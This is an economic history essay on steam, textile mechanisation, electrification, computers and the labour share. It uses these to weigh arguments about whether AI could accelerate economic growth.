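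Steam power spread slowly because the early engines wasted fuel. For work that took a Newcomen engine 30 pounds of coal, James Watt's engine needed 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and those of the early twentieth century 2. High pressure required stronger boilers, which became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s. In a Lancashire mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 in 1870.

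Growth accounting of this kind understates a technology that removes a constraint. It measures what steam contributed to growth but not how much slower growth would have been without it, a limit Crafts points out in similar figures for computers. Without coal and steam, Britain might have run short of energy by 1850 however inventive it was. That would make steam essential to sustaining growth, but it could not have started the acceleration, because land was already losing importance in the late eighteenth century, when there were few steam engines. Coal for heating, the growth of manufacturing relative to farming, and crops grown overseas are more likely reasons for this early decline.

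### What the spinning machines did

Cotton spinning is a clearer example of machines taking over human work. *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning* (2017) excerpts an 1835 account of one-thread spinning wheels that turned "from morning till night in thousands of cottages" but could not keep up with the weavers. The supply of yarn therefore limited how fast cloth could be made.

The labour in a pound of yarn depends on three quantities:

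hours per pound = workers per machine ÷ (spindles per machine × pounds per spindle per hour)

A spinner at a wheel had one spindle. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s, and a jenny in a worker's home might have had 16 spindles. If each spindle worked as fast as the wheel, spinning a pound of yarn took a sixteenth of the time. The larger jennies in workshops had 74 spindles on average, which would have cut the time to a seventy-fourth. The whole process sped up by less than this, because workers still had to clean and prepare the cotton first.

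The other quantities in the formula could improve too. A later machine with twice as many spindles, running 50% faster and needing half as many workers, would cut the remaining hours to a sixth. To measure the actual changes, Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022), in *After the great inventions*, collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery from 1780 to 1835, covering more than 20,000 machines. They conclude that historians have overstated the gains from the first switch from hand to machine, and that larger gains came afterwards, as the machines became bigger and faster and needed fewer workers.

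Economists describe automation as a task passing from labour to capital, as spinning did when the jenny replaced the wheel. Much of the later progress came from improving machines that already did the task, although the falling number of operators suggests that automation also continued. Replacing people therefore accounts for only part of the gain, even in the most famous example of mechanisation.

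Machine spinning grew from about 350,000 spindles in England alone in 1784 to 17.5 million in the United Kingdom in 1845, according to contemporary estimates compiled by Maw and colleagues. But Crafts notes that textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers even in 1851, and that technology had hardly changed farming or most services. If productivity grows by 3% a year in an eighth of the economy and doesn't grow in the rest, total productivity grows by less than 0.4% a year.

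In the cotton industry, cheap yarn made weaving the bottleneck. The number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850 as power looms spread. Mechanising spinning had increased the demand for labour in weaving, until machines took over weaving too.

Spinning machines and steam engines were also less connected than their shared fame suggests. Inventors first developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other power sources, such as hands and water wheels. Treating the Industrial Revolution as a single episode of automation obscures the difference between spinning machines, which reduced the need for labour, and coal, which reduced the need for land.

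### Why the inventions came and kept coming

None of this explains why people invented the machines in Britain, or why they did so at that time. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that it was profitable. Growth and trade in the seventeenth century had made British labour expensive, while coal was cheap. If a machine costs £10 a year and saves 200 days of work, it is worth buying only where a day's labour costs more than a shilling (a twentieth of a pound). The same machine can therefore be profitable in one country but not in another, and inventors have little reason to develop it where nobody would buy it.

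The history of steam fits this emphasis on incentives. Coal was very expensive in Cornwall, where engineers pioneered high-pressure engines that burned less of it. Where coal was cheap, wasteful engines could stay in use longer. But Allen's argument starts from the high wages of the eighteenth century. If Bouscasse and colleagues are right that productivity began to grow around 1600, his account explains how growth continued and why it reduced the need for land, as they note. Something earlier must have started the growth. They suggest several possible causes, including printing and literacy, overseas trade and changes in landownership, but they cannot tell from their data which were responsible.

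Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, gives more weight to knowledge. Earlier societies also had bursts of invention, but they faded. Mokyr thinks Britain's lasted because people had come to believe that they could improve their condition through science and reason. They investigated what worked, made the results accessible, and followed each breakthrough with many small improvements.

The later record of invention supports Mokyr on this point. Half of the most important British patents granted between 1702 and 1841 came before 1795, according to a study that Crafts cites, but half of all patents came after 1823. A few major inventions were followed by many more lesser ones, as Maw and colleagues also find in cotton spinning. Similarly, engineers put much more effort into high-pressure steam after 1850, when the theory of heat finally explained why it worked. But a change in beliefs is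 hard to date or measure, so Mokyr's theory could be made to fit almost any start to growth in these centuries.

Allen and Mokyr can both be right, because incentives may have determined what people invented while knowledge determined how long they could keep improving it. But what the Industrial Revolution implies about AI depends on which mattered more. If the ultimate cause was a better way of producing ideas, the release from land was one of its results, and the relevant question is how AI affects research. If cheap energy and expensive labour were decisive, AI's ability to replace scarce inputs deserves more attention.

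### Could AI do for labour what coal did for land?

*Explosive growth from substitution*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, builds on the study by Bouscasse and colleagues. In its account, cities and early industry grew between 1600 and 1800, but scarce land held them back. Around 1800, steam power allowed a rapid switch away from land, and growth took off. In the post's view, labour is the input that limits growth today, and AI could release the economy from it in the same way.

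The post overstates the historical half of this comparison. It claims that substitution away from land would have produced the observed growth even without other productivity improvements. Bouscasse and colleagues say only that substitution explains much of the increase, and they also find that productivity growth more than doubled. Steam power was also too scarce in 1800 to have caused a rapid switch away from land.

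The basic idea still holds after these corrections, and labour is a bigger constraint than land was. In 1770 land earned about 22% of British income and labour about 61%, so an economy that no longer needed labour would gain much more than Britain gained from coal.

Labour earns so much partly because people do so many different things, and this is the main limit acknowledged in the post's analogy between land and labour. Land supplied mostly food, fodder, fuel and raw materials, and coal could replace much of that by providing heat and motion. According to the post, explosive growth would require AI services to make up most of the economy and to need very little labour at any stage of production, including chip design, data centre construction and electricity generation. Even if AI services grew quickly, the economy could still depend on workers in industries that complement AI, or in ones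 such as health care, where demand rises with income.

As Britain was released from its dependence on land, output grew much faster than land rents. A release from labour should likewise make output grow much faster than total wages, but the post observes that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. As far as its author knows, nobody has seriously measured how much labour the AI supply chain uses, or whether that amount is falling.

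The comparison also concerns economic growth, not an intelligence explosion. Coal heated furnaces and drove looms, but people still had to design each better engine. According to the post, AI might greatly accelerate its own progress, but the effect on economic growth would probably still be gradual because other kinds of capital take time to build.

According to the post, growth through substitution implies no particular pace. It was slow in Britain, where land's share of income took ninety years to fall from 22% to 8.5%, and steam made its largest measured contribution to growth about a century after Watt patented his engine in 1769.

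## Electricity and computers as general-purpose technologies

Coal and steam helped raise growth to its modern rate, and in the United States that rate has barely changed since 1870. Income per person fell far below its trend in the Depression of the 1930s and recovered around the Second World War, but Conversable Economist finds that growth of 2% a year describes the whole period well. A lasting change of even one percentage point would be easy to see. If electricity had permanently raised growth to 3% in 1920, Americans would now be nearly three times as rich as they are.

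The argument from steady growth rests largely on electricity and computers, general-purpose technologies that resemble AI more closely than coal does. Neither changed the long-run growth trend, but after a long delay, each coincided with about a decade of faster productivity growth.

### From one shaft to many motors

The best-known explanation for the delay comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he asked why productivity growth had nearly vanished during a wave of major inventions, and looked for an answer in the history of electric power, which American factories had taken about forty years to use well.

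A factory of the early 1880s usually ran on one steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Belts also ran between floors through holes that let fire spread.

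Manufacturers probably began using electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw power from a dam some distance away, but work inside went on as before.

During the 1890s some factories began to use several smaller motors, each turning a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. A manager could now shut down one department while the others ran, and coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even the largest of these savings cut total costs by less than 1%.

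The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. This needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. But manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials with overhead cranes, and use light single-storey buildings, because the roof no longer held up heavy shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were early adopters describing their own successes, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

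Engineers therefore understood the advantages by about 1900, but most factories did not electrify until much later. The shares below are calculated from the horsepower figures for factory equipment in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors as a share of factory power | Share of motor power using purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
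| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1925 | 73% | 60% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Devine's figure for 1929 is slightly lower, at 78%.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Switching to electricity meant scrapping a serviceable steam plant, and the savings seldom justified that. Electricity also stayed expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities with large power stations brought prices down. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new factories, which they could design around electric motors.

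Other technologies have needed similar preparation. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019) finds that breakthroughs since the Industrial Revolution have taken decades to affect the whole economy. Cars, for example, needed roads, and they helped the suburbs grow only once local governments had written zoning codes for new housing.

### The surge of the 1920s

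Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturers raised output by 64% while hours of work fell by 5% and capital grew by only 8%, according to figures that Devine reproduces. TFP in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, after growing by less than 1% a year for three decades. David and Wright find that productivity growth rose in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few separate inventions.

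Electricity was probably a large part of that cause. Capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most, and this correlation grew stronger over the decade. But war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers. Moving assembly lines and new chemical processes also spread in these years, some helped by electric power and some largely independent of it.

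Britain provides a partial check because its factories electrified under different conditions. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. By the late 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones, but their TFP growth had accelerated less than a third as much, so the effect of electricity evidently depended on other conditions in each country. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to the supply of suitable workers. American employers could hire high-school graduates who readily learned new routines, while in Britain apprenticeships were declining and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them.

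Britain's experience also suggests that the length of the delay can vary. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933 and caught up quickly because it could copy methods that American firms had spent decades developing.

Even in the United States the surge was short. TFP growth in manufacturing fell back to about 2% a year between 1929 and 1937. The Depression makes those years hard to interpret, but one would expect a slowdown if the main gain came from redesigning factories. An owner can replace a bad layout with a good one only once, so the gain is a level effect, spread over the years it takes most owners to rebuild. The surge was also much smaller outside manufacturing. Over the decade of the surge, TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing but by 22% in the private economy as a whole, or about 2% a year.

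Electrification is also an imperfect precedent for automation, because motors mostly replaced other machines, such as engines, shafts and belts. Workers no longer had to oil the shafts and tighten the belts, and they carried materials less often, but much of the gain came from using both labour and equipment more efficiently. The 1920s are therefore better evidence of what a general-purpose technology can do for productivity than of what would happen in an economy where machines take over most human work.

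### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that it was too early to expect computers to raise measured productivity. According to an online summary of his article, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, the first microprocessor was twenty years old in 1990, about as old as Edison's first lamps and power stations had been in 1900, when electric motors supplied only 5% of factory power.

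Businesses had bought few computers until shortly before Solow spoke. According to estimates David and Wright cite, computers and other office machines provided no more than 1.5% of the services American firms got from their equipment in 1979. By 1990 they provided 13.8%.

Firms also used their first personal computers much as mill owners had used their first motors. Many used them as display terminals for an existing mainframe. Others used them to produce better-looking reports, which improved the work of individuals but seldom changed how an office was organised. Output statistics also did not capture some real gains, such as the convenience of being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour.

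Productivity growth then revived. Syverson (2026) estimates that output per hour grew nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004 and about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. The revival justified David's patience with computers, although he and Wright had warned in 1999 against treating the parallel with electricity as a forecast. They thought history could show why it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to follow.

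Syverson estimates that past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Compounded, that leaves productivity 10% to 35% higher than it would otherwise have been. So electricity and computers did raise growth, but only while firms were reorganising around them. Growth fell afterwards, and over 150 years such episodes are barely visible against the trend.

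The reasons for the delay apply much more to the wider economy than to AI research, where a company can use a better model almost at once. A hospital or a construction firm may have to change a great deal before it can make full use of AI.

### The productivity J-curve

David's factory owners gained little at first because they had not yet reorganised. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson add that early figures are also weak because official statistics miscount the reorganisation. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on intangible investments. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* lists new business processes, managers' experience, staff training and software patches among them. If employees build an office block, statisticians count the building as output, but if the same employees redesign the way a company works, statisticians usually count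 their wages as a cost without counting the new design as output.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and ten of them then spend a year redesigning the work. Measured output falls to 90, and productivity seems to have dropped by 10%. If the new design is worth ten units, true output is still 100. The next year all 100 workers make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although the true rise is only 15%. Even part of that 15% is a return on the redesign, a form of capital that the statistics omit. Measured productivity dips below its true path and later overshoots it, which gives the curve its J shape.

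Syverson reports that for earlier technologies, the understatement of productivity could last well over a decade and add up to more than 10%. The J-curve may therefore partly explain Solow's puzzle. It also implies that measurements may have overstated growth during the later revival.

It is hard to tell early on whether AI is following a J-curve, because productivity would also grow slowly if AI had little effect. Separate estimates of intangible investment could help distinguish the two cases, and so could waiting, since the hidden gains should eventually appear in the statistics. The J-curve can't explain 150 years of steady growth, because it affects when the statistics record a gain, and most of these timing errors should cancel out over such a long period.

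### What firms pay for computing

Jones and Tonetti report that payments for the use of information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of income in the US private business sector during the late 1990s. Since 2000 that share has fallen to about 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same years, so firms now use far more of it but pay a smaller share of their income for it.

What happens to the share when computing gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing can replace other inputs. While computing is a small part of the economy, a simple approximation is

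new share ÷ old share = (new price ÷ old price)^(1−σ)

where σ is the elasticity and firms use computers for the same tasks as before. Suppose the price halves. If σ is 2, firms switch to computers so readily that the share doubles. If σ is 1, the extra use exactly offsets the lower price and the share stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the share falls by about 30%, because cheap computing is little use without more of everything else.

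The fall since 2000 is evidence that σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti say it is exactly what such an elasticity would predict, and they use 0.3 in their main calculations. When σ is below one, people and other inputs limit the gains from better software. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2% if σ were 0.5.

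The decline is much weaker evidence of how far below one the elasticity is. The share fell from 4.3% to 3.0%, a drop of about 30%. With a σ of 0.5, halving the price of computing would produce that drop, but the price has fallen by far more than half since 2000. A hundredfold fall would have cut the share to about 0.4%. Either computing replaces other inputs more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies, or firms kept giving computers new tasks, which held the share up. The share's rise in the late 1990s fits the second explanation, since firms were adopting computers quickly then. Without new tasks, a hundredfold fall in price would imply a σ of about 0.92, much closer to one than Jones and Tonetti assume.

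This matters for AI because AI might provide new tasks. For most of this period computers needed instructions from people, so it is no surprise that computing and labour were complements. An AI system that could do a whole job would replace the worker who once had to operate the computer. If AI replaces workers this way in many jobs, its share of income should rise even as its price falls.

### Did the inventions keep growth from slowing?

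American growth stayed at about 2% a year as great technologies arrived, but Charles Jones raises the possibility that it would have slowed without them. In that case, AI could be the latest great idea that keeps growth at 2% for a while longer.

The difficulty is one of arithmetic:

observed growth = growth without the new technology + the technology's contribution

Suppose growth was 2% in a certain decade. Without electricity, it might have been 1.9%, or it might have been only 1% because earlier inventions such as steam could no longer add much. Electricity would have added 0.1 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. Observed growth is 2% in both cases, so we can't infer electricity's contribution from the trend, however long and steady it is.

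Evidence from shorter periods and particular industries is slightly more informative, and on balance it suggests that electricity and computers contributed substantially to growth. Manufacturing productivity surged when factories electrified, and output per hour grew faster when firms reorganised around computers. Growth slowed after both episodes, which is what we would expect if each technology gave a large but temporary boost. But rising wages and the Depression make the first episode harder to interpret, and two episodes are a small sample.

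The objection is weak because it seems to need a coincidence. New technologies would have had to arrive at just the right pace, with effects of just the right size, to offset a slowdown that nobody observed. That would be unremarkable if it happened occasionally, but it needs an explanation if it continued for 150 years.

The equation for ideas that Kremer took from Charles Jones gives steady growth as long as the number of researchers keeps rising at a steady rate. On this account, electricity and computers would be some of the inventions that make up the growth trend, rather than additions to it or lucky events that kept it going. Growth would slow without a continuing supply of such inventions.

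If AI is only as important as electricity, all of these interpretations lead to much the same forecast of another few decades of growth at about 2%. Their forecasts differ for a larger or faster technology. If something unrelated to invention holds growth at 2%, even a very powerful AI might leave the rate unchanged. If inventions sustain the trend, a technology that brought several times as much progress as electricity did, within a few decades, would push growth above 2%, and AI that did research could keep it there by adding to the supply of researchers.

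## Labour share and automation since 1780

American growth stayed near 2% a year while motors and computers spread, so growth figures alone are not enough to tell how much human work machines took over. The labour share can also help measure this if automation measurably affects it, which is the third premise in the argument from history. If this premise is right, the share should fall when automation is rapid. If automation also drives growth, growth should speed up at about the same time.

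### Measuring the labour share

The labour share is the pay of everyone who works, including benefits, divided by the total income from production:

labour share = (pay per worker × number of workers) ÷ (price of output × quantity of output)

The labour share falls whenever output per worker grows faster than pay, if pay is measured in terms of what workers produce. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) equates the gap between productivity and pay with the fall in the labour share. If productivity grows by 2% a year and pay by 1.5%, a labour share of 60% falls to 57% in ten years.

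Statisticians have to decide what counts as pay and what counts as income. Suppose an economy has an income of 100. Employees receive 50, the self-employed 10, owners of housing 10 and companies 30. Companies need 15 of their 30 to replace worn-out equipment.

| Choice of measure | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Count only employees' pay | 50% |
| Also count half of self-employed income as pay | 55% |
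| Then leave out housing | 61% |
| Or keep housing and deduct depreciation | 65% |
| Or keep both and treat another 5 of spending on software and research as investment | 52% |

A self-employed plumber's income pays for the plumber's time and for the van and tools, and nobody records the two separately. Housing income goes almost entirely to owners, so higher rents lower the labour share even when no machine has replaced anyone. Software depreciates much faster than buildings, so when firms switch from buildings to software, capital's share of income before depreciation can rise without making owners any richer.

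The measured labour share also depends on how national accounts treat intellectual property. They used to count a company's spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity. US statisticians now count it as investment, which adds the same amount to output and to capital income. Pay is unchanged, so the measured labour share falls.

The usual figure for the American labour share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP, and leaves out government, non-profit institutions and owner-occupied housing. The Bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector, and it does not deduct depreciation from output.

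### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divide the effect of automation on workers into several forces. Displacement, the loss of tasks to machines, reduces the demand for labour. The productivity effect raises it, because automation lowers costs, so firms produce more and need more workers for the tasks that people still do.

Suppose production consists of ten tasks, firms always spend the same amount on each, and people perform six of them, so the labour share is 60%. If a machine takes over one of the six, the share falls to 50%. Average pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so output per worker has to rise by 20% to keep pay where it was. If it rises by 30%, workers are better off despite their smaller share. If the machine is barely cheaper than the people it replaces and output per worker rises by only 2%, pay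 falls by 15%.

The first difficulty for the premise is that the labour share falls equally far in both cases, so the fall shows that machines have taken over a task from workers but not whether the change did much for growth. The gain may also come later. Jones and Tonetti point out that if firms automate a task just when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and growth comes from later improvements to the machine.

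New tasks can reverse the fall. If the economy in the example gains two tasks that only people can do, people perform seven of twelve and their share recovers to 58%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the effect for AI. The labour share settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and at about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. The simulation uses illustrative values, so it shows only that the outcome depends heavily on new tasks.

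### How better machines can hide automation

The labour share can also stay constant without any new tasks, because better machines can offset the effect of automation. *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Jones and Liu, 2022) calls this a "tug of war" and shows that it occurs when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one.

For example, in a workshop that makes tables, machines cut the wood and people assemble the tables. The workshop spends the same amount on each task, so the labour share is 50%. The elasticity of substitution between the two tasks is 0.5.

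If better machines then reduce the cost of cutting by three quarters, the workshop uses more cutting for each hour of assembly, perhaps to make more elaborate tables, but it still needs assembly. At this elasticity, when a task's relative price falls to a quarter, spending on it relative to the other task halves. Cutting therefore receives a third of spending and assembly two thirds, which raises the labour share to 67%.

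Machines then take over a quarter of the assembly work, at first for the same cost as the workers. Workers keep three quarters of their 67% share, which brings the labour share back to 50%. But machines now do five eighths of the work instead of half, and a table costs 44% less to make if wages have not changed.

The workshop can repeat the process. After four rounds, people do only about 16% of the original work but still earn half of the income, because their work has become expensive relative to the automated work. Costs fall by the same percentage in each round, so growth is steady. Someone who looked only at the labour share and the growth rate would see nothing unusual.

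If the elasticity were above one, better machines would reduce the labour share as well, and nothing would offset automation.

### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that factory owners were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) finds that he was largely right about the preceding decades. British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

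| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen estimates that the labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the mid-nineteenth, then returned to 60% by 1900. The profit share rose from 20% to over 40%, and the annual return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%. This is the best historical case for the premise because the labour share fell while growth was accelerating.

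However, Allen's explanation relies on a shortage of capital and has little to do with machines taking over tasks. In his model, new technology lets each worker do what once took several, so the effective amount of labour grows faster than the stock of capital. He estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was only about 0.2, partly because every new job in a growing city required housing and other construction. Capital was therefore scarce, and its owners earned high profits.

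In the model, the fall in the labour share is also a cause of growth. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come from property owners. Allen estimates that they saved 19.6% of profits and 13.8% of rents. At those rates, investment would be 6.7% of output if profits and rents were each 20% of income, and 9.2% if profits were 40% and rents 10%. By about 1850, capital had caught up with the new technology, and wages then grew with productivity.

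The model reproduces the timing of the pause well, although Allen calibrated it without figures on income shares for the years between 1770 and 1860. But he set labour's share at 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, so the model's results are not independent evidence that the share fell over the whole period.

Crafts disputes that the labour share fell, estimating it at about 60% in both 1770 and 1860. Part of the disagreement concerns prices. The labour share depends on wages relative to the price of what workers produce, such as cloth, rather than what they buy, such as bread. Crafts finds that wages measured in this way kept pace with productivity in the medium term. Workers could still gain little, because war, bad harvests and tariffs on imported grain made food expensive in the early nineteenth century.

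Allen's main figures compare wages adjusted for the cost of living with output in constant prices, so expensive food could look like a shift of income towards profits. When he checks the result using money incomes, labour's share still falls, but only from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841.

The productivity figures have also changed. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, reports Crafts's estimate that output per worker rose by 16% between 1770 and 1820, while wages rose by 12%. That gap would reduce a labour share of 60% to about 58%. But the period ends twenty years before Allen's, so it misses much of the pause.

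The economic historian Gregory Clark goes further and argues that workers gained more than capitalists did. He estimates that output per person rose by only 29% between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73% in an earlier estimate by Crafts, and that wages rose faster than Allen believes. Allen replies that Clark relies on rents from newly let charity property, which rose ahead of average rents during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars, so his method overstates income in 1801 and understates later growth. Estimates made at the time support the lower income figure. Allen also finds that Clark's own wage series shows a pause in wage growth, though a weaker one.

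Another weakness is that historians often have records of daily wages but not of how many days people worked. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf avoid this problem in *Unreal wages?* by using payments to workers hired by the year. They find that estimates based on daily wages understate labour incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Allen's wage series draws on average earnings, so their result does not show how much his labour share would change, but it is another reason to suspect that he overstates the fall.

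The evidence for a pause in living standards is therefore stronger than the evidence for a large fall in the labour share. A fall of a few percentage points in the early nineteenth century seems plausible, but a fall of ten points depends on data that other historians have good reasons to question.

### The stable share of the twentieth century

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed the facts he thought a theory of growth should explain. One was that labour and capital each received a roughly constant share of income over long periods, even as output per worker kept rising. Economists built this fact into their standard models, and many took it as evidence that technology benefited workers and owners about equally.

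Machines nevertheless took over a lot of work in that century. Jones and Tonetti note that a single combine harvester replaces dozens of farm workers, and that elevator operators and typists were once common. Economists disagree about why the labour share stayed stable. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement in the United States reduced labour demand by about half a percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks increased it by about the same amount. In Jones and Liu's model, improvements to existing machines offset the displacement.

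If new tasks protected the labour share, workers will depend on AI learning new tasks more slowly than people do. If better machines protected it, rapid improvement in AI would support wages as long as some essential tasks still needed people. Kaldor's fact does not show which explanation is right, because both predict a constant labour share.

### The decline since the 1980s

The labour share then began to fall. In one set of official US figures, it dropped from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in 2014 that labour's share of corporate income had fallen globally by about five percentage points since 1975, with declines in most countries and industries.

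Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the decline to cheaper equipment, especially computers. The price of investment goods fell by about a quarter relative to consumer goods, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25. The approximation used earlier for computing shows why the elasticity matters. With an initial capital share of 36%:

new capital share = 36% × 0.75^(1−1.25) = 38.7%

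That is a rise of 2.7 points, or about half of the five points. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same fall in prices would have reduced the capital share to 31% and raised the labour share by almost five points. Many other estimates of the elasticity are below one, including Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, which Jones and Tonetti cite.

These estimates may conflict less than they seem to. Jones and Tonetti show that when firms can automate more tasks, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks. As machines get cheaper, the share of spending that goes to the tasks they already perform might fall, but firms might also automate new tasks. Over several decades the second effect could be larger, in which case cheaper equipment would have lowered the labour share by causing automation.

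Automation is one of several possible explanations for the fall in labour's share. Another is market power, which lets companies raise prices further above costs and keep the extra income as profit. If labour accounts for 60% of costs, raising prices from 10% above cost to 20% above cost cuts labour's share of income from 54.5% to 50%, with no change in technology. Simcha Barkai finds that in the United States the share of income paid for the use of capital has fallen along with labour's share, while pure profits have risen. This fits market power better than automation, although the result depends on how one estimates the cost of capital.

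David Autor and colleagues find that much of the American decline came from the growth of very productive companies with low labour shares, and less from a falling share within the typical company. New technology may have helped those companies grow, so this finding does not rule out technology as a cause.

Trade could have lowered the labour share by moving labour-intensive production abroad. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin consider this the leading explanation for the American decline. It explains the global pattern less well, because countries that received the work should have seen their labour shares rise, but China's fell too. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) also cites the weakening of trade unions as a cause.

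Some of the decline may also come from the choice of measure. Elsby and colleagues attribute about a third of the published American decline to the way statisticians estimate self-employed pay. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng find that counting intellectual property as investment explains all of it. The decline still matters because firms really are spending more on software and research, but one cannot treat all of it as income that workers lost to automation.

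### The American share in 2026

In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share of nonfarm business at 53.0% for the third quarter. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, reported that this was the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Small changes in the labour share mean little, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises it often. The Bureau first published 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, and later changed it to 53.7%. For the second quarter, it published 52.9% in August and 52.8% in September. It must have raised the second-quarter figure by November, because 53.0% was then a record low.

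The third-quarter figure may change too. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that on 25 November the Commerce Department raised its estimate of annualised growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the estimate of total pay stays the same, the extra output would lower the labour share by one or two tenths of a percentage point.

A fall to a record low while AI is spreading might look like the trace of automation that the premise predicts. The September release suggests a more ordinary cause. In the business sector, which includes farms, hourly pay rose by 3.5% in the year to the second quarter, productivity by 2.1% and the price of output by 4.7%. The change in the labour share is approximately

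3.5% − 2.1% − 4.7% = −3.3%

which is nearly two percentage points. Had prices risen by 2.4%, as they did in 2025, the share would have fallen by only about half a point. Most of the year's fall therefore came from prices that rose faster than pay. Oil may be part of the reason. Talking Points Memo notes that the war in Iran had raised oil and gas prices to their highest in years, and a producer who sells the same oil at a higher price earns more without replacing anyone.

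Productivity has not accelerated much either. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, according to ANI, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.1% average since 1947.

### Did growth accelerate when the share fell?

The table compares the labour share with growth in each episode. The two American rows use different measures of the share, so their levels are not comparable.

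| Episode | Labour share | Growth in output per worker or per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, about 1780 to 1850, on Allen's figures | Fell from 60% to about 50% | Accelerated from about 0.3% to 1.1% a year |
| Britain, 1770 to 1860, on Crafts's figures | About 60% at both dates | Accelerated |
| Britain, 1860 to 1900 | Rose, on Allen's figures | Steady at about 1% |
| United States, 1987 to 2019 | Fell from 67.8% to 58.4% | Rose for a decade, then slowed to 1.5% |
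| United States, 2019 to 2026 | Fell to a record low | 2.2%, close to the average since 1947 |

Britain before 1850 is the only case in which a falling labour share coincided with a lasting acceleration in growth, and only the more doubtful set of figures shows this. The later British record also fits the premise poorly, because the labour share recovered while growth continued at its new rate. In the United States, growth sped up between 1995 and 2004 but then slowed, even though the labour share was well below its 1980s level.

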